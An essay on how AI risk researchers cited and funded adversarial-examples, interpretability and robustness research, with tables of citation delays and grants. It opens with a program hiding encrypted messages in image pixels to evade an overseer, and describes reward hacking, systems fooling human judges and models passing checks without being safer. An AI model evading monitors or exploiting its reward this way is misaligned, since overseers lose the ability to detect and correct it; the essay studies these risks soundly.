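Even a more intelligent overseer may fail to catch such a system. In one of their examples, a program makes pictures of cats while a second program checks that it is not passing messages to a third. The first program can encrypt its messages with the third program's public key and hide them in the least significant bits of the pixels, which would look random anyway. The second program has no effective way to find them, even if it is more intelligent than the first.

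Research on spam and malware assumed a human attacker. Without one, a filter performs roughly as it did in testing. The AI risk community expected problems even if nobody wanted the system to fail.

The two groups also wanted different levels of reliability. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. They discuss conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one, for example, about 95% of the time, but they consider it insufficient where a single error could do great harm. Madry's network classified 45.8% of attacked photographs correctly, which was a real advance in its field but far below this standard.

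Their assessment of interpretability research is the best evidence that people at the time saw the problems as different. They knew the work of Simonyan, of Zeiler and Fergus, and of Ribeiro, and called more transparent systems "a good first step". But they wrote that research so far had not addressed systems that are highly capable and "may be able to manipulate human supervisors or circumvent their efforts". This was true, but hard to avoid, since no such system existed to test in 2016. Their assessment shows only that the outside work left their main problem unsolved, not that it addressed a different one.

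### Small changes and real attackers

Some machine learning researchers doubted that part of this work addressed a problem anyone actually had. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers that proposed defences against small changes to an input and gave security as the reason. The five researchers included Goodfellow, whose fast attack had done much to popularise the subject. They sorted attackers by the inputs each could submit, and looked for a real product or service that faced each kind.

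| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An altered input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| An altered input that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | A voicemail with hidden commands for a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
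| Anything at all | A face to unlock a stolen phone |

More than fifty recent papers came closest to the first row. In these papers, the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and can change it only within a strict limit. The usual justification was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

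An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures and wait for a mistake. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, as Madry's did on CIFAR-10, make this easier. His MNIST network had withstood many attacks that kept to its limit on pixel changes, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues allowed background pixels to change by any amount. Drawing a line at a random angle across a digit also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

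This supports the claim that there was a delay. Many of the papers behind the rapid growth in robustness research defended against an attack that neither spammers nor misaligned systems had any reason to prefer. But Gilmer and colleagues exempt from this criticism the older research on spam and malware, whose attackers were real, and papers with other motives, such as the one by Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended small changes as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over, though Goodfellow noted that such work could still be useful basic research.

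Gilmer and colleagues objected to the limit on how much an attacker could change an input, and wanted researchers to consider attackers with more freedom. They did not object to studying inputs chosen to make a model fail. They also called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The AI risk community had long worried about this problem.

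### Reward models and adversarial examples

The main reply to the "different problem" view is that a system trained on a learned objective is itself an attacker. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary of an article, for example. People therefore rate some summaries, and a network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings.
2. A second system trains to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.
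3. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an output $x$ and $e(x)$ the reward model's error. The score is then
$$R(x) = V(x) + e(x).$$
Training pushes the second system towards a higher $R$, whether the increase comes from $V$ or from $e$.
4. The reward model is a neural network, and the outside work had shown that such networks make large errors on inputs that a simple search can find.
5. The search for a high $R$ is therefore liable to end at an output with a large $e$, which the reward model rates highly and people would not. That output is an adversarial example against the reward model, and no human attacker was needed to produce it.

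Some overrating occurs even without any special weakness in the reward model. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs, and that $V$ and $e$ are independent and standard normal. The winner's score will average about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error, even though the error averages zero across all outputs. If very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, error makes up even more of the winning score. The work on adversarial examples is a reason to expect this, because carefully chosen changes defeated networks that random noise of the same size hardly affected.

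The core of this reply already appeared in the July 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues, which also contains the best evidence for the objection. They imagine a classifier trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. A system that has to make a screwdriver might then build the object the classifier is most confident about, which could be odd, such as an extremely tiny screwdriver. They cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the finding that classifiers are vulnerable to "exactly the sort of edge cases we are trying to avoid".

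Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the reply to the paper by Madry's group. They designed a worksheet of 15 questions about how a paper affects the risk of an existential catastrophe, and filled one in for this paper. They argue that an advanced system optimising a model that stands in for human values behaves like an attacker with full access to that model, and will exploit its flaws. They concede that the usual limits on pixel changes may be irrelevant, but think the training method could carry over given a suitable measure of distance. Madry's group had not given this reason for their work. The worksheet therefore shows that the paper can be connected with catastrophic risk, but not that anyone made the connection when it came out.

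*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 agenda from the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, extends the argument beyond reward models. It starts from the fact that most plans for making a powerful system safe use other AI systems to help train or check it. If these helpers have exploitable errors, the main system may exploit them. In ratings it describes as subjective, FAR AI rates the danger as high where a helper's scores are the training signal, and as low to medium where the main system only imitates people or the helper only inspects it.

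Inspection also carries risks. A company that has spent heavily on a system will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again. After several rounds, it may have selected a system that passes the check without being any safer. FAR AI compares this with a result from Papernot and his collaborators, in which adversarial training produced networks that resisted the usual attacks but still failed on examples made against another model.

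There was already some direct evidence for the argument. According to FAR AI, reward models for language systems gave high scores to gibberish, and engineers had to add a penalty for straying too far from the original model's text. Another system learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so, which fooled the people judging it.

Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the early defences, draws a similar comparison from the machine learning side in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Language models can look aligned in ordinary use, but people want them to be aligned even in the worst case, and Carlini's field had faced much the same question. The attackers in these examples are still people who trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, so the comparison supports only part of the reply.

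### Where the reply falls short

An attacker looks for the largest error, while a system in training looks for the highest score, and these searches can have different results. If good behaviour is easy to find and serious errors are rare, a system that doesn't search very hard may end up behaving well. The reply shows that more optimisation brings more risk, but not how much optimisation is too much.

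People can also correct the reward model during training. When the second system finds an error, people rate some of the strange outputs that result, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Poor robustness would then mostly mean paying for more ratings. FAR AI accepts that this helps, provided that people respond quickly enough and are not fooled themselves, as they are in the sandwich example.

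The most serious difference is in how the correct answer is obtained. Adversarial training requires little extra labelling because a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so the original label can be reused. An unusual plan for curing a disease can't reuse the ratings people gave to other plans. Somebody has to judge it, and Taylor and colleagues expected that people would find many such cases hard to judge. The discovery that networks have exploitable errors therefore applies to reward models much better than the defences do.

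### The claim that capable systems will not make these errors

Another argument that the outside work addressed a different problem is that adversarial examples may just be a sign of limited capability. If so, a system capable enough to be dangerous would no longer have them, and the researchers of 2014 were studying a temporary defect.

This claim is surprisingly hard to attribute to anyone in particular. FAR AI writes that "the safety community has often assumed" it, but does not say who did. The agenda itself describes a version of it as plausible at first sight but very uncertain. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to it in a worksheet question meant to identify work that human-level AI might make redundant. The question asks whether it is implausible that a practical system could ever do much better than people at the task, and they ticked that box for adversarial training.

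Taylor and colleagues leaned toward the opposite view in 2016, at least about objectives, because they expected more capable systems to be better at finding loopholes in their training. By 2018 the AI risk community was also openly divided over robustness. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, recounts that Yudkowsky named the difficulty of making machine learning robust as one of two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano. Such a disagreement between two of the community's best-known researchers suggests that robustness was the community's problem too.

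The evidence up to 2023 was mostly against the claim. FAR AI cited a leading defence from 2022 that could guarantee the right label for only 54.6% of ImageNet pictures against changes too small to see. AlexNet had labelled 62% correctly ten years earlier, though on unaltered pictures. Even a Go program far stronger than any human player lost to an opponent trained to exploit it. On the other hand, more capable models were often somewhat more robust, and FAR AI did not rule out a breakthrough. It estimated a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI with very large effects on the world), a 45% chance of a later solution, and a 35% chance of none.

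A solution might come too late to help. Even if very capable systems eventually stop making such errors, people will have trained the first of them with earlier reward models, which would still have the flaw.

### Applying the objection to each line of research

The objection applies to many defences against adversarial examples, but not to the discovery of the examples themselves. The research most relevant to reward models showed how easily a search finds a network's errors, and it includes the black-box attacks. Defences against small changes are less relevant, although the problem they address may not be as unrelated to other errors as Gilmer's 2018 criticism suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) argued that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause, in which case progress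 on one should help with the other.

Interpretability does better because it doesn't always need a known right answer. A researcher can make an image for a unit without knowing what the unit is supposed to do. Interpretability may also be most useful for the kind of system that worried Taylor and colleagues. As FAR AI notes, a system that misleads its supervisors can control what it shows them, but it has no direct control over its own weights. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hope that such tools could uncover deception.

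Only methods that look inside the network have that advantage. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so if a system behaves well whenever someone tests it, LIME can explain only the good behaviour. Methods that look inside could also fail if engineers used them as a training target. A network might then develop units that look sensible when examined with the tool, while something else determines its output. None of the outside researchers tested for this, so here the objection is more that their work was incomplete than that it addressed a different problem.

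Research on overconfidence and unfamiliar data shared a problem with the AI risk community almost from the start. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All its pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all its pictures of American tanks on cloudy ones, so it had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would notice which combinations of tank and weather were missing from its data and ask a person about them. They credit Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout with progress towards this, and say their technical challenge is the same one that *Concrete Problems* calls distributional change.

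The two differ in how much reliability is enough. A reward model that is seriously wrong about one output in 10,000 is excellent for most purposes, but a search through a million outputs will find about 100 of these errors, and some may have the highest scores. Calibration does not help much, because it concerns how often a model is right on average, and optimisation selects unusual cases. Katz and colleagues' proofs about neural networks that give advice to aircraft came closest to the guarantees that MIRI wanted, but they required a written rule defining the right answer and a very small network.

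Fairness research is the clearest exception to the claim that outside work assumed a known right answer, because it mainly studied what the right answer should be. COMPAS was meant to measure the risk of crime, but it was checked against arrest records. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model trained for accuracy can exaggerate a pattern that nobody wanted exaggerated. In both cases, a measurable stand-in replaced what people care about, which is also how the AI risk community described a wrong objective. Greater capability does little to resolve the conflict between fairness criteria that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, because no realistic system will perfectly predict who will commit a crime.

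The rest of the objection fully applies to fairness research. The harm from COMPAS came from how people built the program and acted on its results. The program did not search for ways to raise its own score or hide anything from the judges who used it. Fairness researchers said a lot about choosing an objective, but almost nothing about systems that work against the people who chose their objective.

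## When AI risk researchers cited and funded this work

The AI risk community published several research agendas between 2013 and 2017, and their reference lists show fairly closely when the community began using the outside work. People had probably discussed some of these papers earlier, in conversation or forum threads, so the delays below are upper limits.

### Agendas without deep learning, 2013 to 2015

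In August 2013, ten months after the ImageNet result, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a blog post on whether people can inspect AI systems well enough to rely on them. He ranked neural networks among the least transparent methods and said deep learning tended to be "non-transparent" too. His evidence came mostly from engineers who build safety-critical systems, and some of it dated from the 1990s.

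Muehlhauser described activation maximization in a footnote, though not by that name. He cited a 2011 text by Andrew Ng for the idea that one can see what a network has learned by finding the inputs that most activate particular units. Erhan and colleagues had published the method in June 2009, 50 months before the footnote. The footnote also mentions Pulina and Tacchella's verification of very small networks.

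Muehlhauser tentatively concluded that people who want safe AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. Zeiler and Fergus published one such technique three months later. MIRI's agendas did not cite it until July 2016.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's main technical agenda and cites no papers on deep learning. Most of the agenda concerns idealised reasoning, such as how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. MIRI deliberately chose problems that few other people were studying.

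One of those problems was nevertheless close to the outside work on unfamiliar data. Suppose a training set labels many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of needless suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and a system that learned this rule could start building smiling mechanical dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method that finds the ways in which the training data is uninformative and asks people about them. They called this ambiguity identification and cited another MIRI report for further discussion. By July 2016, MIRI was citing Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout when discussing the same problem.

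In January 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of FHI and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, drafted *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. It accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed. Three of the draft's 95 references, including Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, are about verifying neural networks or using them in high-assurance systems. None of the 95 is a paper on adversarial examples or visualizing networks. The drafters had therefore looked at outside research, but mainly at formal methods.

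Two passages omit relevant earlier research. The part on security proposes using machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malware, but does not discuss attackers who fool the classifier itself, which researchers had by then studied for about ten years. The part on long-term research raises the question of whether and how learned versions of human concepts would generalise to radically new contexts, and states that "little work has been done on this topic". That was fair if it meant work on very capable systems. But in 2011 Torralba and Efros had measured how badly a learned concept of "car" carries over between photograph collections, and in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had made AlexNet misclassify images of many different things as ostriches.

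The drafters had contact with machine learning researchers, and thanked Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Tom Dietterich, among others, for feedback. But the paper on adversarial examples isn't on the list. It is also missing from the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which kept the remark about little work.

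### One question in a long survey

The Future of Life Institute also produced a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey cites the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, one of its 137 references, for a single research question about how the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning could affect deep reinforcement learning, in which a deep network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The question covers what new risks might result and how easily people could reduce them. As a safeguard, the survey suggests that an agent should need at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before deciding what the situation is.

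The question is a good one because it moves the problem from programs that label pictures to systems that act. It is one of well over a hundred items, ranging from unemployment to the danger that an AI could censor information in its own log files.

The survey was probably first published in early 2015, about 13 months after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. The latest dates in its reference list are from early 2015, and its introduction addresses "potential grantees", which makes most sense before the Future of Life Institute chose its first grantees in mid-2015. However, the institute's web page for the survey (2016) gives 25 January 2016 as the date of first publication, which would make the gap 25 months.

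The survey covered interpretability research less well. Its contributors thought that people would need to see inside an advanced system to catch it planning to deceive them, and that this might matter even more than containing it. On how well transparency scales, they cited Muehlhauser's blog post. They did not cite Zeiler and Fergus or Simonyan and colleagues, who had been making pictures of the insides of large networks for more than a year.

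### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Jacob Steinhardt published the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in 2015. He hoped other AI researchers would also explain their views of the risks. He included a section on how near-term research could serve long-term goals, and a year later he helped write a full agenda for such research.

Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and argued that one can study them without assuming anything about superintelligence. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

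- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for a tidy office by covering messes with something it can't see through.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
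- Distributional shift: habits that work well in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers choose the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is needed when the right objective is impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is right. Amodei and colleagues found considerable earlier research on exploration and distributional shift but much less on the other three problems, which largely determined where they could draw on outside work.

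Distributional shift got a full section. Some of the researchers had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and seen them make confident mistakes on noisy ones. They wanted a model that often does well on new data and can detect when it is doing badly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) began its discussion of distributional change with reweighting training examples. This method assumes that the correct output for a given input is the same in training and in use, and the paper stressed that a system may fail without warning if that assumption is false.

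As an alternative they proposed models that make assumptions about only part of the data. Their simplest example is

$$y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0 .$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to predict, $w^*$ a list of unknown weights and $v$ the noise. The only assumption about the noise is that it averages zero at every value of $x$; its size and shape can vary with the input. The average of $y$ at each $x$ then equals $\langle w^*, x\rangle$. Changing how often different inputs occur doesn't change this relationship, so the same $w^*$ still gives the smallest squared error. This works only if the true relationship is linear, which it is not for photographs. But it shows that a method can keep working under some shifts without a complete description of the data. Much of the literature behind this part of the section comes from statistics and econometrics, and deep learning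 plays a fairly small role in it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. It points out that a reward for an abstract goal may have to come from a learned model, and cites Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues on the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples. It suggests adversarial training as a possible remedy. This short passage contains the central idea of the argument that a system can act as an attacker on its own reward model.

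"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives fairness, security and transparency one line each in a list of related problems near the end. Its introduction strongly supports research on fairness and security, but sets it aside because the paper is about accidents. Only the line on transparency covers work on visualizing networks, which Chris Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped to make famous. When Olah announced the paper, he wrote that it was essential to ground concerns about AI in real machine learning research.

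### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI's machine learning agenda followed in July 2016. In it, Taylor and colleagues required solutions to apply also to systems much more capable than those of the time. They rejected any method that depends on a system failing to discover a fact or think of a strategy.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" used more research from outside the AI risk community than any earlier MIRI agenda. It cited three papers on interpretability, Gal and Ghahramani's paper on dropout, and papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues on classifier errors.

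### The delay for each paper

For each of eight papers, the table gives the earliest use in these agendas. It counts *Concrete Problems* as a document of the AI risk community, which is debatable. Excluding it would move the earliest use of the papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Gal and Ghahramani to only a month later, when MIRI cited both.

| Outside paper | Appeared | Earliest use in an agenda | Delay in months |
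|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus, projections | November 2013 | Taylor and colleagues, July 2016 | 32 |
| Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples | December 2013 | *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, probably early 2015 | about 13 |
| Simonyan and colleagues, saliency maps | December 2013 | Taylor and colleagues, July 2016 | 31 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, fast attack | December 2014 | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 18 |
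| Nguyen and colleagues, meaningless images | December 2014 | Taylor and colleagues, July 2016 | 19 |
| Gal and Ghahramani, dropout | June 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 12 |
| Papernot and colleagues, black-box attack | February 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 4 |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME | February 2016 | Taylor and colleagues, July 2016 | 5 |

The median delay is between 15 and 16 months. Seven of the eight first uses come from two documents published about a month apart, so later papers necessarily had shorter delays. The drop from nearly three years to a few months therefore does not show that the community was getting quicker. The table mostly reflects a single change in the summer of 2016, when two groups wrote agendas about machine learning and looked up what already existed.

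The table also leaves out papers that none of these agendas used, which makes uptake look quicker than it was. But agendas are published rarely, which can make uptake look slower. Someone at MIRI could have read Zeiler and Fergus in 2013 and had no occasion to cite them for years.

### From citations to research

Citing a paper takes a few minutes, so it is weaker evidence that AI risk researchers took up a problem than spending months on it or funding someone else to. The citations in MIRI's second agenda are an example of this weaker evidence, because MIRI did little work on the agenda and largely set it aside in 2017.

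In February 2017, 38 months after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, OpenAI published a post called "Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples". OpenAI described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that people could work on in the short term, and one hard enough to need a serious effort. The post also reported attacks on agents that had learned to play video games, which is close to a question in the Future of Life Institute's survey from two years earlier. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a review of research on adversarial examples, recommended the post on 28 February.

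It is debatable whether this counts as uptake, because Goodfellow and Papernot, two of the writers presenting adversarial examples as a safety problem, had produced much of the outside work themselves. Arguably, a laboratory with ties to the AI risk community took up the research by employing Goodfellow and lost much of the expertise when he returned to Google.

In May, the Future of Life Institute (2017) also published an article that discussed recent work on adversarial attacks and defences. The writer had the impression that attacks were still ahead but defences were starting to catch up, partly because adversarial training now worked on larger models. Carlini and Wagner showed the same month that they could defeat ten detection methods, and in June Madry and colleagues published a much stronger form of adversarial training.

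*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was a clearer sign of a research programme. It listed four problems, and the first was robustness, including robustness to adversarial attacks. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote it with Hendrycks and Carlini, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, which had only one line on security. Carlini came from outside the AI risk community.

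### Grants

Funding for related research came before most of the citations. In mid-2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded its first 37 grants, worth about $7 million, mostly from Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. These were large sums for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

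Many of the grants did not involve deep networks, but Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech received about $120,000 to study when a deep network will be wrong, and Percy Liang at Stanford received about $255,000 for research on detecting failures and on robustness. These grants funded new research on problems that outsiders were already studying, and did not build on any one paper. If they count as uptake, the delay from the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks is about 19 months, and the community was funding this kind of research a year before *Concrete Problems*.

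In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford about $1.3 million over four years for AI safety research by Liang's group, which worked partly on adversarial examples. In January 2018 Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a method for training a small network that also produces a proof of how far an attacker could lower its accuracy. For handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error rate above 35%. This guarantee is weak in practice, but it holds against every attack within that limit, including ones not yet invented.

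Open Philanthropy's first grant specifically for machine learning security seems to have been $100,000 to Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr at Stanford in 2018. In 2021 it made a series of grants for adversarial robustness, including about $1.4 million to MIT for Madry's research. Direct support for interpretability research at universities came later. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $560,000 for research on the internals of language models by David Bau, the lead author of *Network Dissection* (2017).

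## Why AI risk researchers took it up slowly

A typical delay of 15 or 16 months is not long by academic standards, and some of it is the time it takes to write an agenda. But the AI risk community expected AI systems to fail in dangerous ways, and in 2014 its main technical institute published an agenda that cited nothing on how deep networks fail. Critics call this neglect, while defenders say it was sensible for a few people to leave some problems to the many others who could work on them.

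### The charge of territorialism

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2016 baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, told the alignment community to stop engaging in "textbook territorialism". He was commenting in the Alignment Newsletter on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 paper with Carlini and others. He objected to people who exclude or "sneer at" researchers whose problems matter for both present and future systems, such as those working on adversaries. He thought the community was failing to welcome very able people because they did not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible that has supplied many of the AI risk community's members and much of its money.

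His main argument was that the open problems needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning field to work on safety. He thought few of those people would join an agenda devoted only to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. So he and his co-authors left out the term AGI, did no more than hint at extinction, and tried to attract researchers with interesting problems and the prospect of prestige.

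This is weak evidence about the years before 2018. Hendrycks was describing attitudes around 2021, named nobody who had sneered, and had worked on robustness himself. But he wrote that he started planning the paper five years earlier, so he had probably been watching the two communities since about 2016.

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a later series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, is more measured. It describes honesty in AI systems as well known to the safety community and adversarial robustness as well known in mainstream machine learning. Hardly anyone in either group was working on systems that avoid acquiring power. This looks more like two groups specialising in different topics than one group ignoring the other.

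The strongest version of the charge may be about failing to recruit researchers more than about overlooking papers. AlexNet made most earlier computer vision methods obsolete within a few years, and safety techniques designed for those methods would probably have become obsolete too. Researchers' careers last longer than techniques, so a community that had recruited doctoral students in machine learning in 2013 might have had several professors by 2020, each training students of their own.

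### Five explanations and their predictions

The division of labour is only one possible reason for the delay. The table lists five, along with the topics the community would probably take up first if each were true, and the people who would probably do it.

| Explanation | Topics taken up first | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| Members left crowded problems to others | Topics with few researchers, until they fill up | Existing members |
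| Members wanted proof, and thought testing inadequate | Formal verification and other guarantees | Mathematicians and logicians |
| Members feared speeding up AI | Topics with little effect on performance | Existing members, with some holding back |
| Members lacked training in machine learning | Topics that need no experiments on networks | Newcomers from machine learning |
| The communities met separately and distrusted each other | Topics whose researchers were socially closest | People who belonged to both |

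These explanations do not exclude one another, and some of them make similar predictions.

### The rule of choosing uncrowded problems

Soares and Fallenstein explained in MIRI's 2014 agenda how they had chosen its problems. Each problem had to be tractable enough for people to make progress at once, specific to aligned systems, and unsafe to leave to future AI systems. It also had to be uncrowded, meaning that there was not already plenty of research on it and that ordinary AI research might never solve it.

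Their example of a crowded problem was program verification, which means proving that software does what it should. They called it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out primarily because "a vibrant community" was already studying it. That is a good reason for a small institute, because one more paper would have added little to a large literature, whereas a third researcher can make a big difference to a problem that only two people are working on.

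The critics accept the principle of favoring neglected topics. *Pragmatic AI Safety* rates topics for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and gives honest AI and power-averseness the maximum three dots for neglectedness. So the two sides disagree about which topics were crowded and how to treat the people who work on crowded topics.

The rule of choosing uncrowded problems does not explain well how the AI risk community treated adversarial examples. Few researchers worked on them in 2014, but many did by late 2017, so someone following the rule should have entered early and then considered leaving. The community did roughly the opposite. Its agendas first discussed the subject at any length in 2016, and its main series of grants for this work came in 2021.

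The second half of the rule is a better defence. Companies wanted to sell image classifiers and self-driving cars, so it was reasonable in 2014 to expect their engineers to fix such an embarrassing fault without help from MIRI. Many people did work on the problem, but they did not solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted results that would help with almost any sufficiently advanced system, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. That was a reason not to depend on the leading method of the day, which might be replaced. Deep learning has remained the leading method, but nobody could have been sure in 2014 that it would.

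Still, researchers who leave work to others need to know what those others have produced, or they gain nothing from the division of labour. Soares and Fallenstein named verification and explained why they omitted it. They did not mention adversarial examples, so nothing in the agenda suggests that they had considered the subject and decided to leave it to others.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that when AI ethics takes fairness and AI safety takes alignment, problems on the boundary may belong to neither group, and each may rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. They do not measure how often this happens. MIRI's work on ambiguity identification, which overlapped with older research on unfamiliar data, may be a mild case of such rediscovery.

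### The demand for more than testing

MIRI's second reason for its choice of problems was that good test results were not enough. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. A program that imitated evolution had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features the experimenters thought relevant.

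Soares and Fallenstein concluded from such cases that extensive testing and a feeling of confidence were not enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe. They wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why that system should solve it. Researchers could not write the explanation until such systems existed, but they could already begin work on the statement.

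MIRI researchers compared their task to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of every possible continuation. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can learn from the description what their shortcuts should approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal general intelligence.

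If AI risk researchers preferred proofs, we would expect them to take up verification first, and they did. Muehlhauser's 2013 post and the 2015 draft of *Research priorities* both cited verification research but not the new work on adversarial examples in deep networks, although that work had not yet appeared when Muehlhauser wrote his post.

But the same preference should have made MIRI keen to cite adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that networks which did well in testing failed on images that looked identical to ones they got right, which is strong evidence that testing is not enough. Their paper was a year old when the agenda came out and dealt with the leading method in AI, while the radio example came from a twelve-year-old experiment on circuits. This suggests that Soares and Fallenstein did not know the result, or did not connect it with their own subject, rather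 than that they rejected it on principle.

By July 2016, MIRI was citing LIME and the work on dropout, neither of which proves anything about how a network will behave. The standard of proof had not changed much, so that standard cannot be why people didn't read this kind of research earlier.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Soares and Fallenstein also required that a problem be focused, because they feared that people might build powerful systems long before having the tools to use them safely. They therefore preferred research that would help with aligned systems in particular over research that improved AI in general. On this view, if a fix for adversarial examples would improve every network, that was a reason not to work on it.

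People discussed the question in 2018 under a LessWrong post, *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. The post quotes the researcher Andrew Critch warning against telling people who care about AI safety to go into ordinary AI research, except very junior people who want to build up their skills. Critch says his reason is "not a fear" that they would do marginal harm by advancing AI. His warning implies that some people in the community were recommending ordinary AI research more broadly.

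The comments addressed the issue more directly. One reader doubted that anyone could separate safety research from research on capabilities, or what AI systems can do. A system that has to learn human values, for instance, would need to learn from fewer examples, which is also a goal of capabilities research. Another reader pointed to evidence that a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples and its ordinary error rate might be the same problem.

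Part of this evidence was a theorem by Gilmer and others about points on a sphere. In rough outline it goes like this:

1. Take a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, nearly all the surface lies close to any equator one cares to draw. A random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt d$ above or below it.
2. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a small share $\mu$ of the surface. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a single round cap at one pole.
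3. The edge of that cap is at a height of about $z_\mu/\sqrt d$, where $z_\mu$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$.
4. For any other arrangement of the errors, the average distance is no greater. So

$$\text{average distance to the nearest error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{z_\mu}{\sqrt d}.$$

With 10,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, $z_\mu$ is 2.33 and the limit is about 0.023. Two random points on the same sphere are typically 1.4 apart, so almost every point is very close to an error.

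The first reader answered by picturing a white sheet with red dots marking the errors. The error rate is the share of randomly thrown darts that land on red, and vulnerability depends on how far the darts that land on white are from the nearest red. For the same total red area, many tiny dots put some red near every dart, while a few large dots leave most darts far from any. This is right for a flat sheet, but on a high-dimensional sphere even the best arrangement leaves errors close to nearly every point.

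The reader then concluded that if the two problems are linked, better accuracy makes systems safer and solving adversarial examples makes them more capable. In the extreme version of this argument, all software progress is good and only hardware progress is dangerous. This undermines the distinction between safety and capabilities on which the worry depends, and it gives no reason to avoid robustness research.

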